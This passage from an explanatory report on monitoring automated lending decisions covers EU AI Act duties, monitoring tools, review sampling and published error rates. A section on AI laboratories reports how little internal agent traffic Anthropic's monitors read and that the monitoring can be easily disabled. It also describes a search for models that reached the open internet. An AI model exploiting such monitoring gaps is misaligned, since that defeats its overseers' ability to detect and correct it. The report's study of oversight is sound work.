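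That link may be weak in finance. In the text on the European Commission's website, the duty to monitor and the duty to inform the provider are in the same sentence, and regulated financial institutions fulfil "the monitoring obligation" by following financial services law. It is unclear whether following that law also fulfils the duty to inform. A contract between the lender and its vendor could settle this.

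Article 73 covers serious incidents, which might include a refusal based on ethnic origin. After the lender tells the vendor about an incident, the vendor must report it to the authorities as soon as it has established that the system was the cause. Mondaq gives the deadlines as 2 days for widespread breaches and incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for everything else. The vendor may file an incomplete report first.

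The vendor then has to investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The authorities have seven days to act and can take the system off the market.

Most of the lender's 10,000 wrong decisions would never go through this procedure. A refusal based on an outdated income figure is probably not a serious incident, even if the same mistake happens to hundreds of people. The vendor would hear about it only through Article 26 or a contract.

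The July 2026 amendment barely changed this exchange of information. It removed the requirement to use a Commission template for the monitoring plan, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Vendors can therefore organise their plans more freely, but a lender with three vendors may get three sets of indicators that it can't easily compare.

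It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm, says the postponed dates apply to the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the two articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that the duties can't begin before those rules apply.

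### What a contract can add

The lender can ask for more than the law gives it. Three terms would help most:

- **Logs.** For every decision, the vendor records what the model received, what it returned and which exact version ran. If an update turns out to be faulty, the lender can then find every applicant it affected.
- **Version notices.** The vendor announces each change 30 days ahead and offers both versions during that time.
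- **Audit access.** An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, may examine the vendor's results for individual test cases and run detectors on the activations.

The second term could save a lot of work. In 30 days, the lender makes about 82,000 decisions. It can run both versions on all of them and have people review only the files on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 1%, reviewers read 820 files, which costs about €5,500 at ten minutes each. The reviewers can tell which version is better, although they won't see the mistakes that both versions make. If the interface allows it, the lender can also test for unannounced changes to check whether the vendor keeps its promise.

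A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, while a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Privacy also limits what the lender and vendor can exchange. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. The lender can often avoid sending the file, since a case number and a short verdict, such as "wrong refusal, income misread", may be enough for the vendor to find the request in its own log.

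Trade secrets are harder to work around, because some of the information that helps an auditor also helps a competitor. Log probabilities, a model's figures for how likely each next word is, make changes to the model much easier to detect, but researchers have also used them to work out parts of secret models. According to Cai and colleagues, several large providers removed or restricted an interface option after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full output probabilities. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned any log probabilities.

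### Should the provider check the decisions?

Rare faults are the best reason to have the provider check decisions. Suppose the model confuses two applicants with the same name and date of birth in one decision out of 100,000. A lender that makes a million decisions a year has ten such cases, and 50 such lenders using the same model have 500. If 2% of the people affected complain, each lender gets one complaint every five years and will probably treat it as a one-off. The provider could get ten a year, notice the pattern and correct the fault for all 50 lenders.

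But the vendor gets those ten complaints only if the lenders pass them on. Without them, it has almost no reference answers for its 50 million scores a year. In 2025, Anthropic received every request that its faults affected, and the faults still went undetected for weeks.

The vendor would also need each lender's rules, because a refusal at 42% of income is correct under a 40% limit and wrong under a 45% limit. To judge individual cases, it would need the payslips of applicants to all 50 lenders, which would put a lot of personal data in one place. The vendor also has a reason to search less thoroughly, since finding a widespread fault could mean reporting it to the authorities and losing customers.

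The vendor can still run the checks that need access to the model's internals and return a flag with each score, without revealing its activations or training data. The lender could test the flag by having its reviewers read a random sample of flagged and unflagged files. If 10% of the flagged decisions are wrong but only 0.9% of the others are, the flag is useful. If 1% are wrong in both groups, the lender can ignore it.

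## What do monitoring tools deliver in practice?

The lender can use existing tools for some of its checks. The market for AI monitoring tools is growing quickly, according to Rao and colleagues, and includes commercial and open-source products. The table sorts the tools by function, though a single product may combine several functions.

| Kind of product | What it can show | What it can't show |
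|---|---|---|
| Logging and tracing | What went into the model, what came out and when | Whether the answer was right |
| Dashboards and drift alarms | That approvals, response times or flags have changed | Why they changed, or which applicants got a wrong decision |
| Filters that block outputs | Which outputs matched a forbidden pattern | Errors that match no pattern |
| Automated scoring | An estimate of quality for every decision | How often the estimate is wrong, unless people label a sample |
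| Review queues | Who read which file, for how long, and what they decided | Whether they would have noticed an error |
| Compliance records | That the lender followed a procedure | That the procedure works |

### Logs, dashboards and alarms

A trace is a log of the steps an application took to produce one answer. The plumber's trace might show that the software read an income of €2,500 from a database at 10:02, calculated a debt ratio of 42% and sent a refusal at 10:03. The trace records these steps accurately, but if she really earns €2,800, nobody could tell from the trace alone. Once she sends in a payslip, the trace shows where the wrong figure came from.

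Dussert describes a typical set of tools: Langfuse for traces and audit logs, and Prometheus and Grafana for checking that the servers work properly. Dussert considers them technically solid but points out that they don't show whether the outputs comply with regulations. Dussert has an interest in this argument, having developed govllm, an open-source tool meant to fill the gap, but a record of response times clearly can't show whether a refusal was lawful.

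A dashboard can reveal a change sooner than a small human sample can. The lender's checker flags about 1,125 decisions a week, and chance alone would move that number by about 65 in either direction. If the error rate doubled, the checker would flag about 160 more decisions a week, which should stand out within a week or two. A reviewer who reads 183 random files a week has about a 30% chance of detecting the increase in any given week. But a rise in flags could also come from a change in the checker or the mix of applicants, so somebody still has to read files to find the cause.

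### Filters and automatic scores

A filter checks an output just before it takes effect and can block it. The online shop could block every refund above €200, or use a trained classifier to stop replies that contain another customer's address. The filter's log lists the outputs it blocked, but not the ones it wrongly let through. A filter can also block too much, as the keyword filter did in the C-Trace tests.

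When a filter blocks nothing, it can be hard to tell without testing it whether it has nothing to block or is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used the company's models with a setting intended only for internal use. The setting turned off blocking and logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. To find them later, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. Each day, the lender could send its filter a few outputs that it should block, and raise an alarm if any get through.

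Automated scoring tools use LLM judges to grade outputs. In govllm, a judge grades an output from 0 to 1 on criteria such as transparency and data protection. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If *w* is the weight and *s* the grade, the overall score is

Σ *w* × *s*

Suppose an output gets 0.9 for transparency (weight 0.5), 0.8 for data protection (weight 0.3) and 0.3 for accessibility (weight 0.2). The overall score is 0.75, which hides the poor accessibility. The tool therefore also has a minimum score for each criterion and stops sending requests to a model that falls below any minimum.

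The score can only be as reliable as the grades it is based on. In Dussert's small test, even the best judge often disagreed with the reference labels, and no judge was best on every criterion. With judges like these, a fall from 0.75 to 0.72 on the lender's dashboard might not reflect any real change.

### Review queues and compliance records

A review queue assigns flagged cases to people and records what they do with them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that the software around an AI agent can include approval checkpoints, which limit what the agent can do on its own. The shop's agent, for example, might have to wait for an employee's approval before paying a refund.

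Reid and colleagues also contrast computer code, which software can test and where errors show up quickly, with legal work, which a qualified practitioner has to check. A lender's rule about "stable income" is more like the legal example, so a queue can organise the reviews, but qualified people still have to do them.

The queue's timestamps can help detect careless review, and would immediately reveal batch approvals like those at Cigna. But they don't show whether a reviewer who spent ten minutes on the plumber's file noticed the outdated income. To measure whether reviewers catch such errors, the lender needs to plant known errors in some files.

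Compliance software stores documents such as the vendor's instructions, test reports and signed approvals. These records can prove that the lender held its quarterly review on time, but not that the review would have found a fault. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system stays compliant after it passes an assessment.

### What practitioners told NIST

A lender that wants to compare monitoring tools may struggle to find independent tests. At a NIST workshop, a participant asked whether commercial tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them.

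The workshops were part of the research for NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues. The researchers started with 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts from industry and universities, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by topic.

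The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the lender, functionality includes whether the error rate is still 1%, and operations includes whether the vendor's interface responds on time. A product can be excellent at monitoring operations but useless for monitoring functionality.

Participants said they had no standards to measure their monitoring against and that it was often unclear what to monitor. One complained that metrics differ so much between uses that shared tools are hard to build. The lender therefore can't look up how sensitive a credit checker should be, and a vendor's "95% accuracy" may not mean the same thing as a competitor's.

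Several participants said that thorough monitoring is expensive. One said that either monitoring has to become cheap enough to be practical or companies have to be willing to pay more. Human review adds to the expense, and qualified staff are hard to find.

The shortage of ground truth came up in both the workshops and the literature. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite describes reference labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A monitoring product doesn't solve this, because the lender still has to supply the right answers.

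Scattered logs were another problem. The plumber's score may be in the vendor's log, her income in the lender's database and her refusal letter in a third system. Unless all three use the same case number, somebody has to match the records by hand.

One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a tool had detected an anomaly. Others asked how to recognise that a model had become outdated and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Another warned that most people ignore automatic feedback forms or fill them in only when unhappy, so a dashboard of customer ratings has much the same weakness as appeals.

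The report records practitioners' comments and earlier research, but it doesn't test products or measure how common these problems are. The workshop attendees may also work for organisations that take monitoring more seriously than most. Some of the findings matter less for a conventional scoring formula because the report focuses on generative AI. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, lists several open questions, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

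### How many hospitals check their AI?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US government-funded survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. The table covers only the hospitals that used predictive AI in this way.

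| What the hospital checked | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hospitals check their models more thoroughly than they used to. In 2023, 63% evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But in 2024, about four in ten still did not report monitoring most of their models after introducing them. Almost all the hospitals that didn't report a check said they didn't know whether it had been done, which suggests that the person answering was not always closely involved in the work.

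About half of the hospitals responded, and each described its own practice. A hospital that tested a model once on 200 patients could give the same answer as one that checks a model's predictions every month. None of the three questions was about verifying predictions for individual patients.

### The error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish figures on how accurate their automated moderation is. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the EU's standard template.

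The table gives the platforms' own figures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The last column gives the share of tested posts that must have broken the rules, assuming the platform measured all three figures on the same posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
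| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The calculation is short. If *q* is the share of violations, *s* the sensitivity and *P* the precision, the software misses *q* × (1 − *s*) of all posts and wrongly flags *q* × *s* × (1/*P* − 1). Together, these mistakes must equal 1 minus the accuracy, *a*, so

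*q* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − 2*s* + *s*/*P*)

According to the reported figures, YouTube's software judged 98.9% of posts correctly but caught fewer than two in every 1,000 violations. Only about 1% of posts were violations, so software could judge nearly all posts correctly while flagging almost none. The low catch rate may reflect an unusual way of counting, since YouTube reported catching 99.96% of violations in ads.

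TikTok's figures look much better, but they seem to come from a set in which nearly every post broke the rules. Most of those posts may have already been flagged, in which case the figures would reveal little about violations that nobody noticed. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of posts, because a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 95% would make the accuracy at least about 89%. A regulator therefore can't rank the platforms by these numbers. The lender should ask any vendor that quotes accuracy how many of the test cases were wrong decisions.

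Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, as all the platforms were required to do. They also found that the reports often contradicted the public database to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't label any decision in the database as fully automated.

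### How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

AI laboratories have the technical skill and access that the lender lacks, but they don't check everything either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, gives the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's AI monitors read.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of traffic |
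|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes researchers about 50 trajectories a week, each the whole series of steps an agent took on a task. By comparison, the lender's six reviewers would read about 1,125 flagged files a week, though a trajectory may take much longer to read than a loan file. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that the system doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it.

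Anthropic also lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to code), security monitoring and ways for outside users to report problems. These could catch failures that the automatic monitor misses, because they use different evidence.

Searching for past incidents of one kind takes a separate effort. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases where Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 960 people a full year, so Anthropic used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal workings. Even so, it found one January incident only in August.

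### A combined scheme for the lender

The lender can run automated checks on every decision and have its reviewers focus on the decisions that are likely to be wrong. First, fixed rules are used to recalculate figures such as the debt ratio for all one million applications. Then an LLM judge compares each decision with the file. Suppose the rules and the judge together flag 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, the same rates as the checker in the earlier example. People review every flagged decision and a random sample of the rest.

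| Part of the scheme | Decisions checked | Reviewers needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and LLM judge | 1,000,000 | 0 | 58,500 flags, including 9,000 real errors |
| Human review of the flags | 58,500 | 6 | 6,300 errors corrected |
| Random sample of unflagged decisions | 9,500 | 1 | About 7 errors found, and an estimate of how many the software missed |

The seven reviewers cost about €453,000 a year. Adding 100 seeded errors per reviewer costs another €5,000, and the judge might cost up to $79,000. Licence fees and the engineers who maintain the software are extra. Full review would correct 700 more errors but cost €6.7 million.

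The figure of 6,300 corrections depends on both the checker and the people. The lower sensitivity in the next table is what GPT-5.4 mini achieved on database queries.

| Share of errors flagged | Corrections if reviewers catch 70% | Corrections if reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| 64% | 4,480 | 1,920 |

The lender should therefore test both the judge model and the reviewers on its own files before it relies on the scheme. If reviewers catch only 30% of the errors deliberately planted in those files, a better judge model won't help much.

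### What the lender could tell a regulator

After a year, the lender could truthfully report the following:

- Software checked all 1,000,000 decisions against the lender's rules, and people read 68,000 of them, or 6.8%.
- Reviewers overturned about 6,800 flagged decisions.
- Reviewers caught 70% of 700 seeded errors.
- An estimated 400 to 2,000 of the decisions that the software passed were wrong.

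The second figure is higher than 6,300 because reviewers also overturn some correct decisions, about 500 if they make this mistake 1% of the time. The lender sees only the total. It could pay a second person to confirm each change for about €45,000.

The last figure comes from the random sample. The 9,500 files contain about ten errors, and the reviewer finds about seven of them. She may also mark about 95 correct decisions as errors, so a panel has to re-examine about 100 files before the lender can use the result. Scaling seven errors in 9,500 files up to 941,500 decisions, and correcting for the 30% she misses, gives an estimate of about 1,000 errors. The range is wide because the estimate is based on only seven errors. The estimate also assumes that she catches real errors as often as seeded ones.

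The lender couldn't say that a person had checked every decision, or that the remaining decisions were right. On these assumptions, about 3,700 of the original errors remain, including 1,000 that the software missed and 2,700 that reviewers accepted.

### What the lender could tell a refused applicant

The lender could tell an applicant which data it used, which rule or score led to the refusal, and whether a person had read her file, but it couldn't guarantee that the refusal was right.

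A decision that a reviewer confirmed is about 50 times as likely to be wrong as one the software didn't flag, because the software sends reviewers the doubtful cases. Reviewers leave about 51,700 flagged decisions unchanged, and 2,700 of those, or about 5%, are wrong. Among the decisions it didn't flag, about 0.1% are wrong.

The most useful thing to tell the plumber is probably that the lender used an income of €2,500. The rules and the judge may have used the same outdated figure, but the plumber knows what she earns and can spot the mistake in a few seconds, at no cost to the lender.

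### Reversing decisions and stopping the system

Finding an error helps the applicant only if the lender can still act on it. Under the DSA, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict their posts. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed about 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Millions of people got a post or account back, though as with insurance appeals, the 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions.

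The lender can reverse a refusal by offering the loan, but the offer helps less if the applicant has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender therefore needs reviewers who can change a decision themselves, and software that updates every system that recorded the refusal. Otherwise, another department might refuse the applicant again.

If many decisions are going wrong at once, the lender may have to stop the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a pause. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests before release had not covered. It suspended access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

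The lender can't simply pause the system, because 2,740 people apply every day, and deciding every application from scratch, at half an hour each, would take about 170 loan officers. It could return to the previous version of the model, if the vendor still offers it, or stop only the part that has failed. If the fault affects self-employed applicants and they make up 10% of the total, about 17 loan officers could handle their applications while the system continued to process the rest. The lender needs to set up these options in advance, including who is authorised to stop the system at the weekend.

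### Finding similar past cases

One confirmed error can help reviewers find many others. Suppose the plumber's outdated income came from a data file that the lender also used for 4,000 other applications. If the log records where each figure came from, an employee can list those applications in minutes, and reviewers can read them all for about €27,000. If a quarter of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they correct 700 errors at €38 each, compared with about €62 for each correction made from the checker's flags.

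If the log records the income but not its source, the lender can't pick out the 4,000 files. It would have to search all its applications for signs of the same fault, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. The log should therefore include the source of each figure, the versions of the model and the checker, their verdicts and any change a reviewer made.

The lender also has to keep the log long enough. The AI Act's minimum is six months, but a borrower may not default until the third year of a loan. By then, a lender that kept its logs for only six months could no longer find out why the system approved the loan or who else it approved for the same reason.
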